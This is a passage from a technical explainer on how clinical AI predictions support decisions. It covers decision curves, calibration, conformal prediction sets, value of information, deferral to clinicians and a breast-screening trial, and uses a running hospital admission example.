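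Comparing net benefit at different thresholds is also misleading, because net benefit is measured in true positives and the two hospitals may not value a true positive equally. The calibrated system's net benefit is 0.071 at 5% and 0.060 at 10%, but this does not show that the system is more useful to the more cautious hospital.

### Cost curves

Computer scientists have a similar plot, the cost curve, in which lower is better. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compared decision curves with a type of cost curve called a Brier curve. It rescales the costs of the two mistakes so that they add up to 2, which gives

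loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × FN/N + t × FP/N]

where FN is the number of missed events (false negatives). For the calibrated system at a 5% threshold, the loss is 2 × (0.95 × 0.020 + 0.05 × 0.180) = 0.056. This is the hospital's 0.56 units per patient after rescaling the costs from 19 and 1 to 1.9 and 0.1. The two measures are related by

net benefit = event rate − loss / (2 × (1 − t))

so 0.1 − 0.056/1.9 gives 0.0705 again. At any one threshold, both measures therefore favour the same model.

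Net benefit and the Brier curve can disagree when someone combines results from several thresholds. Net benefit gives a true positive the same value at every threshold, while the Brier curve keeps the combined harm of a false positive and a false negative fixed. Millard and colleagues show that neither assumption holds in general. A younger man may want a prostate biopsy at a lower risk than an older man would, partly because he has more years of life to gain from finding a cancer. Missing a cancer does him more harm, but an analyst who averages net benefit over both men ignores that difference. If different models are best at different thresholds, the analyst has to work out how much harm each kind of error actually does in each group.

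The Brier score is the area under the Brier curve, so it averages the loss over every threshold from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. The harmless update leads to bad decisions only at thresholds between 23.6% and 50%. The Brier score favoured the harmful update because it includes these thresholds, even though they are irrelevant to this hospital. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes a dispute over whether the Brier score is suitable for medicine and offers the compromise of averaging only over the relevant thresholds, such as 5 to 20%.

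Millard and colleagues also borrow the upper envelope from cost curves, a line that shows the highest net benefit a model could reach through recalibration alone. At a 5% threshold, the harmful update achieves a net benefit of 0.029, but recalibration could raise it to 0.0705. By correcting the probabilities, the hospital could recover all 788 units it is losing without buying a new system.

Some researchers train models to maximise net benefit. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, train a simple points-based score to maximise a weighted sum of net benefits at chosen thresholds. Their method performed competitively with standard ones on eight public datasets and a large set of credit records. Because the method adds net benefits from different thresholds, whoever sets the weights must deal with the problem that Millard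 and colleagues raise.

### Criticisms of net benefit

Few published decision curves have confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues defend this with the example of a person hurrying home who can take either of two buses. If one has averaged 30 minutes and the other 35, she should take the quicker one even if the difference is not statistically significant. This argument is good when she has to choose now and loses nothing by switching. It is weaker for a hospital deciding whether to buy a system, because the hospital could collect more data first. Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help show whether more research is needed, and Hoessly recommends displaying them. The hospital's saving of 340 units has a 95% interval of roughly 170 to 510, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

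Net benefit also leaves out the burden of running the system, which matters if the system needs an invasive test. To include it, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking a doctor how many patients they would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 200, the analyst subtracts 1/200, or 0.005, from the system's net benefit, and the hospital's saving falls from 340 units to 245. If the answer is below 56, the hospital should admit everyone.

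The formula also omits how well the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues reply that the threshold already reflects this, since a more effective treatment has a lower threshold. This argument assumes that the treatment prevents the same proportion of events in everyone who receives it. Another version of the method is for models that predict each patient's benefit from treatment.

Perhaps the fairest criticism of a decision curve is that it reduces all the consequences of a decision to one number, the threshold. Vickers and colleagues agree that this is a simplification and recommend a fuller decision analysis when the result is not clear-cut. Hoessly adds that net benefit is arbitrary unless the threshold is based on the real harms and benefits.

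### Acting on a forecast as if it were true

A company that sells the same system to many hospitals does not know their thresholds, or even which actions they can take, but calibration gives all of them a guarantee. If 10% of the patients with a stated risk of 10% deteriorate, a hospital can use that figure to calculate the average loss from each action for those patients, whatever losses it assigns to the outcomes. The action with the lowest expected loss at each stated risk therefore has the lowest average loss, at least for a hospital that decides on the stated risk alone.

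*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the two parts of this guarantee "no surprises" and "no regrets". With the calibrated system, the hospital can calculate its total cost of 560 units before it knows any outcomes. After the harmful update, it would expect a cost of about 280 units but incur 1,348. The surprise is the difference of more than 1,000 units, and the regret is the 788 units that better decisions would have saved.

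The guarantee has the same limits as calibration. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out that a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative, or wrong about patients with a particular medical history. A doctor who knows that history may have good reason not to rely on the stated risk.

### Decision calibration

Calibration is much harder when there are many possible outcomes. A system that divides its probability among dozens of skin diseases can produce an enormous number of probability lists. Full calibration requires each list to match how often the diseases occur among the patients who receive it, and the data needed for this grows exponentially with the number of diseases.

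*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes a weaker requirement, decision calibration. The developer chooses a set of possible users, each with their own losses and actions. For each user, the average loss calculated from the forecasts must equal the actual average loss, both when the user follows the decision rule that suits their own losses and when they follow a rule that suits another user in the set. A user's own rule has the lowest calculated loss by definition. Since the calculated losses equal the actual ones, no other rule in the set can give that user a lower average loss.

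Suppose the hospital's system gives the middle band 18% and the high band 87%. Both figures are wrong, but together they correctly imply about 80 deteriorations among the 260 patients. A hospital with a 5% threshold would make the same decisions as before and correctly expect a loss of 560 units. But an intensive care unit with a 20% threshold, for which a miss is a loss of 4 and a false alarm a loss of 1, would turn away the whole middle band, whose true risk is 23.6%. It would expect a loss of about 239 units but actually lose 298, compared with only 260 under the hospital's rule. The system is decision-calibrated for the hospital alone but not for a set of users that includes the intensive care unit.

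The usual test of a language model's confidence is whether answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Zhao and colleagues prove that this test is equivalent to decision calibration for a very narrow set of users. For these users, all wrong answers are equally bad, and the only alternative to accepting an answer is to say "I don't know" and take a fixed penalty. A dermatologist who thinks that missing a melanoma is much worse than a false alarm is outside that set, so a model that passes the test could still mislead her.

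The data needed for decision calibration grows much more slowly with the number of diseases if users choose among a limited number of actions. The guarantee still holds only on average, so the forecast may be wrong for any particular patient.

### Calibration decision loss

Calibration decision loss measures how much a system's users could lose by trusting its forecasts. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) compare what a person gains by trusting the forecasts with what she would gain if each forecast were replaced by how often the event occurred when that forecast was given. The loss is the largest such difference over all possible decision problems, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1.

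In their example, half of a system's rain forecasts are 40% and half are 60%. It rains in 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Every forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.2. But a person who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing from these errors, because 40% and 20% are both below her threshold, and 60% and 80% are both above it.

Only people with thresholds between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80% lose by trusting the forecasts. At a 30% threshold, a false alarm might mean a loss of 3 units and a miss a loss of 7. A person with that threshold acts when the forecast is 40%, but the event then happens only 20% of the time, so her average loss is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Doing nothing would have given an average loss of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so trusting the forecast loses her an extra 1 unit on average. At a 70% threshold, she doesn't act on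 the 60% forecasts when she should, and loses the same extra amount. The hospital, with its 5% threshold, would act on all the forecasts, corrected or not.

Adding an option can create a loss where there was none. Suppose a correct guess about rain pays 1, a wrong guess pays 0 and a safe choice always pays 0.61. Someone who trusts these forecasts expects guessing to pay 0.60 on average, so she makes the safe choice every time, even though guessing would have paid 0.80.

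Hu and Wu show that the calibration decision loss is never more than twice the ECE and never less than its square. A tiny ECE therefore means a small loss for everyone, but a modest ECE may still allow a large loss at a hospital where a mistake can do great harm. The harmful update has an ECE of 0.056, so the hospital could lose up to 0.112 times its worst-case loss per patient. That worst case is 19 units, so the limit for 1,000 patients is about 2,100 units, well above the actual loss of 788.

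### Checking these properties from data

The forecasts in these examples take only a few values, so counting outcomes is enough to check them. Checking is much harder when a system gives almost every patient a different risk. If only one patient has a stated risk of 4.17% and only one has 4.18%, each either deteriorates or does not, and one outcome is not enough to show how often patients with that stated risk deteriorate.

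Gopalan and colleagues proved that, for this reason, no finite number of cases is enough to estimate the calibration decision loss in general. The problem remains even if we consider only smooth corrections to the forecasts. If we instead consider only corrections that never reverse the order of two forecasts, the loss can be estimated, and the number of cases needed depends only on the precision required. With enough cases, isotonic regression finds a single order-preserving correction that is almost as good as any other for every possible set of costs. A hospital can therefore use it before its doctors have agreed on a threshold.

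Decision calibration can also be hard to check. In *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied users with more complicated preferences, such as investors who especially fear large losses. Describing such preferences can take a very large number of quantities, and the data needed to check the system grows at least with the square root of that number. The difficulty arises because people switch abruptly from one action to another at a threshold. If they instead choose with some randomness, favouring actions with lower losses, the data needed no longer depends on the number of quantities. This may be a realistic description of how people behave, but few hospitals would want doctors to randomise their choices to make a system easier to check.

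*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) examines how far a system's forecasts are from the nearest perfectly calibrated ones. A moderate number of cases is enough to avoid overestimating this distance by much, but estimating it accurately can require far more, because the number needed grows with the variety of possible cases. A large measured distance is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, while a small one may only mean that the sample was too small to reveal it.

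A hospital that suspects errors in its risk predictions but has too few outcomes to correct them can change its decision threshold instead. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider a patient with a predicted risk of 4% when the threshold is 5%. They recommend the threshold that minimises the worst possible regret, given how large the errors might be. In their test on traumatic brain injury data, the more cautious threshold gave a higher net benefit in some realistic cases.

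If the 4% could be wrong by 2 percentage points, the patient's true risk is between 2% and 6%. Sending him home would waste at most 0.2 units and admitting him at most 0.6, so the hospital should still send him home. If the estimate could be wrong by 8 points, his risk could be as high as 12%, and sending him home could waste up to 1.4 units. Admitting him would waste at most 1 unit, because his risk cannot be below zero, so the hospital should admit him.

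## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A man with chest pain could have any of a dozen conditions, and a hospital rarely has enough past cases to check that an AI system's probability for each one is calibrated. The system can instead give the doctor a shortlist, such as "heart attack, angina or pulmonary embolism". A prediction set is a shortlist built to contain the true answer with a frequency chosen in advance, such as 90%, called its coverage. The usual method is conformal prediction. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, works with any model that scores each possible answer.

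### Building the list

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the procedure. The hospital collects past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whom the developers did not use to train the model. It gives each one a score for how badly the model fitted the truth, usually 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If a patient had angina and the model gave angina 70%, the score is 0.3. The hospital then sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

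k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the share of misses it will accept. This score is the cut-off. For a new patient, the system works out the score that each diagnosis would have if it were the true one, and lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the hospital has 19 past patients and wants 90% coverage. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is the second-highest score. If that score is 0.85, the system lists every diagnosis it gives a probability of at least 15%.

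| Diagnosis | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 48% | 91% |
| Angina | 27% | 5% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 16% | 1% |
| Acid reflux | 6% | 2% |
| Muscle strain | 3% | 1% |

Patient A's list has three diagnoses and patient B's has one. A longer list tells the doctor that the model is less sure.

The procedure works because, if the new patient resembles the 19 past ones, her score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the cut-off, in which case the list contains her true diagnosis. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, or even good, but a poor model produces longer lists for the same coverage. With fewer than nine past patients, k is larger than n, and the hospital can reach 90% only by listing every possible diagnosis.

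*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) used prediction sets to classify cancers. One breast cancer patient's set included two subtypes with different levels of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. This suggested doing another laboratory test before treating the patient. Across four tasks, the set contained the true label in 79.7% of cases where the model's top answer was wrong. Any model could reach that figure with large enough sets, so it is impressive only if the sets were small.

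### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee is

probability that the list contains the true answer ≥ 1 − α

and it holds if the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. A flu outbreak breaks this assumption, because the new patients are then systematically different from the old ones. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, built lists with a target of 95%. Coverage was 96% on ordinary photographs but tended to be about 80% on photographs that they had blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost. Some newer methods give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, or move the cut-off as misses come in.

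Even when the assumption holds, the probability is an average over all the sets of past cases that the hospital might have collected, so the true coverage for a particular set can be lower. With 19 past cases, there is about an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 80%. With 1,000, it will usually be between 88 and 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee holds for any number of past cases, inexperienced clinicians may rely on far too few.

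The probability is also an average over patients. Suppose the lists contain the true diagnosis for 809 of 860 younger patients (94%) and for 91 of 140 patients over 80 (65%). Overall coverage is then 90%. If the hospital has enough past cases from each group, it can calculate a separate cut-off for each, just as it can calibrate each group separately.

Conformal prediction can guarantee 90% coverage on average across patients, but not for each individual. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for almost every patient without further assumptions about the data, although some medical papers describe conformal prediction as "personalized". A system that listed every possible diagnosis for a random 90% of patients and none for the rest would meet the average guarantee.

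### Limiting an expected loss

Ordinary conformal prediction treats a missed heart attack and a missed muscle strain as equally bad. Conformal risk control limits the average loss instead of the share of misses. The hospital chooses a setting that it can make more or less cautious, such as the length of the list or the risk at which it admits patients. It then takes the least cautious setting for which

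(total loss on the n past cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss on one case and α is now the largest average loss it will accept. In effect, the hospital adds one imaginary patient for whom everything goes wrong. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next patient is then at most α.

Suppose the hospital wants the average loss from missed deteriorations to be at most 0.4 units per patient. If it sends home only the low-risk band, it misses 20 deteriorations among its 1,000 patients, with a loss of 19 units each. The result is (380 + 19) / 1,001 = 0.399, just under the limit. With only 100 patients and two misses, the result is (38 + 19) / 101 = 0.56, so the hospital would have to admit everyone until it had more cases.

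This works because a more cautious setting never increases the loss from missed deteriorations. It can increase the hospital's total cost, however, because admitting more patients also adds needless admissions. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that when losses can rise as well as fall, the procedure may allow an expected loss almost as large as the worst possible one. One repair, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also describes, replaces each patient's loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This is useless for the hospital because each of the 900 patients who stay well costs 1 unit when everyone is admitted. The repaired average could therefore hardly fall below 0.9, while the actual average cost of the best policy is 0.56.

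*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes a more promising approach, starting from the proof. It shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one case hardly changes the result. Procedures whose losses only decrease are stable, but others may be too.

Rare, severe errors remain hard to rule out. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) built prediction sets for three kinds of medical image and tested whether the data could support a limit on severe errors in the resulting actions. It certified an overall limit of 5% for COVID-19 images and for a collection of skin images, but could not certify a 1% limit for any image type. There were too few severe cases to support that limit, even if none had led to an error. A hospital needs about 300 severe cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and more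 if it tests several claims at once.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A doctor needs a rule for choosing an action from a list of possible diagnoses. One rule is to choose the action with the best worst case across the diagnoses on the list. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* proves that this rule limits the harm. When the true diagnosis is on the list, the loss cannot exceed the worst case for the chosen action. If the list contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time, the loss therefore stays within that limit at least 90% of the time.

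*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves two stronger results. First, if the doctor knows only the list and its coverage, no other rule has a better guarantee across all the situations that fit what she knows. Second, if she wants the best outcome she can be, say, 90% sure of achieving, she loses nothing by working from a list designed for her particular actions and losses. To minimize her expected loss, however, she needs the probabilities.

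The two aims can lead to different decisions. Kiyani and colleagues used a table that rates how good each of four actions is for each of four chest X-ray findings. Subtracting each rating from 10 gives a loss. Suppose a patient has the probabilities below, and the 90% list contains "normal" and "COVID-19".

| True condition | Probability | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
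| Normal | 80% | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| COVID-19 | 15% | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Pneumonia | 3% | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Lung opacity | 2% | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **Expected cost** | | 2.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| **Worst case on the list** | | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Taking no action has the lowest expected cost, but ordering more tests has the lowest worst-case cost. Over 100 such patients, testing would cost about 320 units more than taking no action. The worst-case rule would also lead to testing if the probability of COVID-19 were 5%, as long as COVID-19 stayed on the list. If these two conditions are the only possibilities, testing has the lower expected cost only when the probability of COVID-19 is above about 43%.

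In an experiment on real X-rays, Kiyani and colleagues found that minimising expected loss with a calibrated model led to no action for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. Their method, with 98% coverage, brought this below 10% and reduced the average benefit by less than 5%. That trade-off looks good, but a hospital that finds the 60% unacceptable could also conclude that the table gives too little weight to missed cases, and correct it.

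Worst-case choice can be the less cautious rule, because it ignores any outcome not on the list. Among patients with an 8% risk of deteriorating, a list containing only "will not deteriorate" is right 92% of the time, so it meets a 90% target and the rule sends them home. At the cautious adviser's costs, the expected cost per patient is 1.52 at home and 0.92 on a ward. A hospital with a 5% threshold would need coverage above 95% to rely on this rule.

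### Whether lists suit the people who decide

Hullman and colleagues argue that prediction sets are poorly suited to many decision makers' needs. Unlike calibrated probabilities, a prediction set does not show which of its members are more likely, so a doctor has no single best way to use it unless she wants to guard against the worst case.

A 95% list contains the right condition 95% of the time, averaged over all lists, so the figure may not hold for a particular list. In one example, conditions A, B and C normally have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% list contains only B and C. A doctor might use those probabilities to divide the 95% between B and C, giving them 63% and 32%, and leave 5% for A. That could understate A's probability, because lists that leave out the most common condition may be wrong much more than 5% of the time.

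Their other main objection is that the coverage guarantee takes no account of things a doctor can notice but the model cannot, such as how ill a patient looks. Hospitals usually keep a doctor involved because they expect her to notice such things, but the guarantee may not hold for the patients she has reason to worry about. If she knows nothing beyond what the model knows, the hospital might do better to automate the decision. Hullman and colleagues accept that this objection applies equally to calibrated probabilities. They also accept that a list might prompt a doctor to think more broadly, and that worst-case reasoning may be appropriate in some medical decisions.

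Earlier experiments give some support to lists. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Participants got no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal list with the same coverage as those three answers. In all three tasks, people with conformal lists were more accurate than people with the model's top three. On emotions, they scored 59.1% against 55.4%.

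The conformal lists were also shorter on average, so the experiment cannot show whether people benefited from the signal of uncertainty or from having fewer options to consider. Nobody saw the model's probabilities, the alternative Hullman and colleagues have in mind. On the emotion task, the model alone was right 67.2% of the time, more often than the people using its lists.

Zhang and colleagues did compare conformal lists with probabilities. Their 600 participants each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. They had no help, the model's top answer with its confidence, its top ten answers with their confidences, or a conformal list without confidences. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct labels.

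| Photographs | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter lists | 56 | 65 | 74 |
| Altered, easy | 90 | 86 | 80 |
| Altered, hard, shorter lists | 17 | 36 | 45 |
| Altered, hard, longer lists | 41 | 30 | 51 |

Lists helped most on hard photographs, where the model's top answers were often wrong, and did worse than the alternatives on easy altered photographs. The lists in the last row had about 91 labels on average, and participants would have done just as well without them, since people without any help scored 52%.

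A list can also restrict what people may choose. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who labelled noisy images, with 16 possible labels. Participants who had to choose from the list were more accurate than those who could also choose another label, across the range of coverage levels that the researchers considered competitive. Those who could choose another label seem to have overruled the list too often. Without help, people were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% for the model.

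A doctor who must choose from a list will be wrong whenever the correct diagnosis is missing from it, even if she would have found it herself. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, used conformal risk control to limit how often people make errors they would have avoided without the list. They found that reducing this harm can also reduce overall accuracy. Their guarantee depends on an assumption about how people would have answered with a different list, and no experiment can fully verify that assumption.

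The best coverage depends on who is using the list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always recognises the true answer if it is listed and a guesser who picks from the list at random. With 95% coverage and five answers on every list, the expert is right 95% of the time and the guesser 19%. With 85% coverage and two answers, the figures are 85% and 42.5%. Doctors probably fall between these extremes, but these experiments tested members of the public on everyday tasks, so the results are weak evidence about diagnosis.

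### Free-text answers from language models

When a language model chooses from a fixed set of diagnoses, the procedure is the same as for a classifier. *ConfAgents* (2025) uses split conformal prediction in a diagnosis system with several AI agents, and treats a prediction set with one answer as a sign of high confidence. Free-text answers are harder to handle because nobody can score every possible sentence. The hospital can group sampled answers by meaning, as it would to calculate semantic entropy, and score each group by its share of the samples. The prediction set is then a list of groups.

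However, the model may never produce the right answer. If the right answer appears among ten samples for only 85% of past questions, no cut-off can achieve 90% coverage with that many samples. The method also requires grading each past answer as right or wrong. If another language model does the grading, the guarantee covers the answers it marks as right, including any that are actually wrong.

A system can split a long answer, such as a summary of a patient's history, into separate claims and delete the least certain ones. Conformal risk control can then limit how often a summary still contains a false claim, because deleting claims never adds one. It can't directly limit the share of claims that are false, because deleting a true claim can raise that share. If one of five claims is false and the system deletes a true one, the share rises from 20% to 25%. Deletion can also mislead readers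 by removing a true claim, such as an allergy warning, and a limit on false claims doesn't account for this.

Exchangeability is especially doubtful for a chatbot. Doctors may ask it different questions once they learn what it does well, and each question in a conversation depends on the earlier answers. The cut-off, like a calibration correction, needs recalculating whenever the model or prompt changes.

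## Deciding whether to act, hand over or find out more

A doctor who is unsure whether to admit a patient can order another test or ask a colleague before she decides. Both take time or money, so she needs to know how much they are likely to improve the decision. This improvement is the value of information:

value of information = lowest expected cost now − average lowest expected cost once the result is known

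The average weights each possible result by its probability. The test's value can't be negative before its price is subtracted, because the doctor can always ignore the result.

With perfect information, the hospital would know which of its 1,000 patients will deteriorate. It could then admit those 100 and send the other 900 home, bringing its total cost to zero. With the AI system's three risk bands the total is 560 units, so perfect information is worth 560 units, or 0.56 per patient. The hospital can therefore rule out giving every patient a test that costs 0.6 units, however accurate it is.

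### What an imperfect test is worth

Suppose a blood test costs 0.1 units and, in every band, correctly identifies 90% of the patients who will deteriorate and 90% of those who will not. In the low band, it is positive for 18 of the 20 patients who will deteriorate and for 72 of the 720 who will stay well. If the hospital admits everyone with a positive result, it makes 72 needless admissions and misses 2 deteriorations, at a cost of 72 + 2 × 19 = 110 units. Sending the whole band home costs 380 units, so using the test saves 270. Testing all 740 patients costs 74 units, which leaves a net saving of 196.

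| Band | Lowest cost without the test | Lowest cost with the test | Value of information | Price of testing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 380 | 110 | 270 | 74 | 196 |
| Middle | 162 | 111.2 | 50.8 | 21.2 | 29.6 |
| High | 18 | 18 | 0 | 4.8 | −4.8 |

In the middle band, a negative result lowers a patient's risk from 23.6% to 3.3%, which is below the 5% threshold, so the hospital can send him home. In the high band, it lowers the risk from 62.5% to only 15.6%. The hospital would admit these patients whatever the test showed, so testing them wastes money. Testing only the other two bands reduces the total cost from 560 units to about 334.

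Information has value only if it could change the action, and the AI's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether it could. The AI's predictions are least certain in the high band, where the risk is closest to 50%, and most certain in the low band, where each patient has a predicted 97.3% chance of staying well. But the test is most useful in the low band, because the risk there is close to the threshold and each mistake the test prevents would have meant a loss of 19 units.

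The same arithmetic shows which individual patients to test. For a patient with risk p, the expected loss is 19p if he stays at home and 1 − p if he is admitted to a ward. If he is tested and the result is followed, the expected loss is 0.1 for the test, 0.1 × (1 − p) for a possible needless admission and 0.1 × 19p for a possible miss, a total of 0.2 + 1.8p. Testing has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 1.2% and 28.6%. Pauker and Kassirer derived general formulas for these two limits in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

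Their formulas treat every result as positive or negative, but many tests return a number. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this simplification makes testing look less worthwhile than it is. In the high band, an ordinary negative result doesn't lower the risk enough. A very low reading would bring the risk below 5% if such readings were at least 32 times as common in patients who stay well as in those who deteriorate. If enough patients had such readings, the test could be worth doing even in the high band.

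### Declining to answer

An AI system can also leave a case to somebody else, which machine-learning researchers call the reject option. The standard rule comes from a 1970 paper by Chow. If a wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs 0 and declining to answer costs c, the system should answer only when

probability that its best answer is wrong ≤ c

For a yes-or-no question, this means answering "yes" when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answering "no" when it is below c, and declining in between (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). If c is 0.2, the system declines whenever the probability is between 20% and 80%. It does not need an exact figure outside that range, since 88% and 96% both lead to "yes". Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that a confidence score often only needs to rank the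 cases correctly.

The basic rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With c at 0.2, the system would send the hospital's low band home and pass the middle and high bands to a doctor. Suppose instead that the hospital uses its own costs for the two mistakes, and that each handover costs 0.45 units, including the doctor's time and her mistakes. Handing over is then best when 0.45 is less than both 19p and 1 − p, so when the risk is between 2.4% and 55%. The doctor would see the low and middle bands, and the system would admit the high band by itself. This reduces the total cost from 560 units to about 446.

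To choose how often a system should decline, developers often plot its error rate against its coverage, the share of cases it answers. The hospital's system gives this curve if it always predicts the more likely outcome and answers its most confident cases first:

| Bands answered | Coverage | Answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.0% | 2.7% |
| Low and middle | 95.2% | 7.4% |
| All three | 100% | 8.8% |

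A system can achieve a low error rate by answering almost nothing, so an error rate means little without the coverage. The curve also weights all errors equally. Answering only the low band gives a low error rate of 2.7%, but all 20 errors are missed deteriorations, with a total loss of 380 units.

Coverage also depends on who the patients are. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that AI systems handled an average of 42.3% of X-rays without a radiologist, but the figure ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% between publications. Much of the difference came from whether researchers studied a general population or a group at higher risk of disease.

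Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule does badly when the estimates contain large errors, and that separate thresholds for each class can help. A different problem arises when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. The system may give him a confident 1% risk because his condition was absent from that data. Hendrickx and colleagues use "novelty rejection" for declining to predict in such cases and "ambiguity rejection" for declining when the evidence supports more than one outcome. Most classifiers are trained only to distinguish outcomes, so they need a separate check of how unusual a case is.

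### Learning when a person would do better

Chow's rule sets the same price on every handover, although a doctor may be excellent at one kind of case and poor at another. Learning to defer takes this into account. The system hands a case over when

expected cost of the person's decision + price of the person's time < expected cost of the AI's decision

Developers estimate both sides by training a routing model on past cases for which they have the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues in 2018, and to Mozannar and Sontag, who in 2020 developed a training method with theoretical guarantees.

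People and AI systems often have different strengths. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at diagnosing early disease. A system that chose between them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74 to 92%.

Most tests of learning to defer have used simulated human answers. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used real readings of 324 chest X-rays by radiologists working with and without AI help. For each of 14 possible findings, the routing model could use the AI's answer, send the case to a radiologist working unaided, or send it to a radiologist who had seen the AI's output. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9% and radiologists with AI help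 92.3%. The best routing model reached 97.5% while passing 38.2% of cases to a radiologist. Without the option of an AI-assisted reading, deferral reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

A routing model given only the finding in question did just as well, at 97.5%, and adding the image did not help. The model seems to have learned which reader was better at each finding, not which images were difficult. A hospital could do the same with a short written list of which reader to use for each finding. The gain may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers pooled answers from radiologists who had read different images into one artificial "radiologist". Two larger datasets gave similar results, but there the researchers simulated the AI's answers and the AI-assisted readings.

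A model can also hand a case over to another AI system. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small specialised model for classifying clinical text passed 16.8% of cases to a general-purpose model. This raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.887 to 0.980.

### A trial in breast screening

Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that those scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The AI therefore determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but never cleared one by itself.

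*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, which rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit but does not show a reduction. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the false-alarm rate was the same. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

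This is much stronger evidence than a test on old images. However, the AI also helped the radiologists spot cancers, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the routing. It also doesn't show whether an AI could safely clear mammograms that no radiologist sees. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

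### Limited time, delay and shared mistakes

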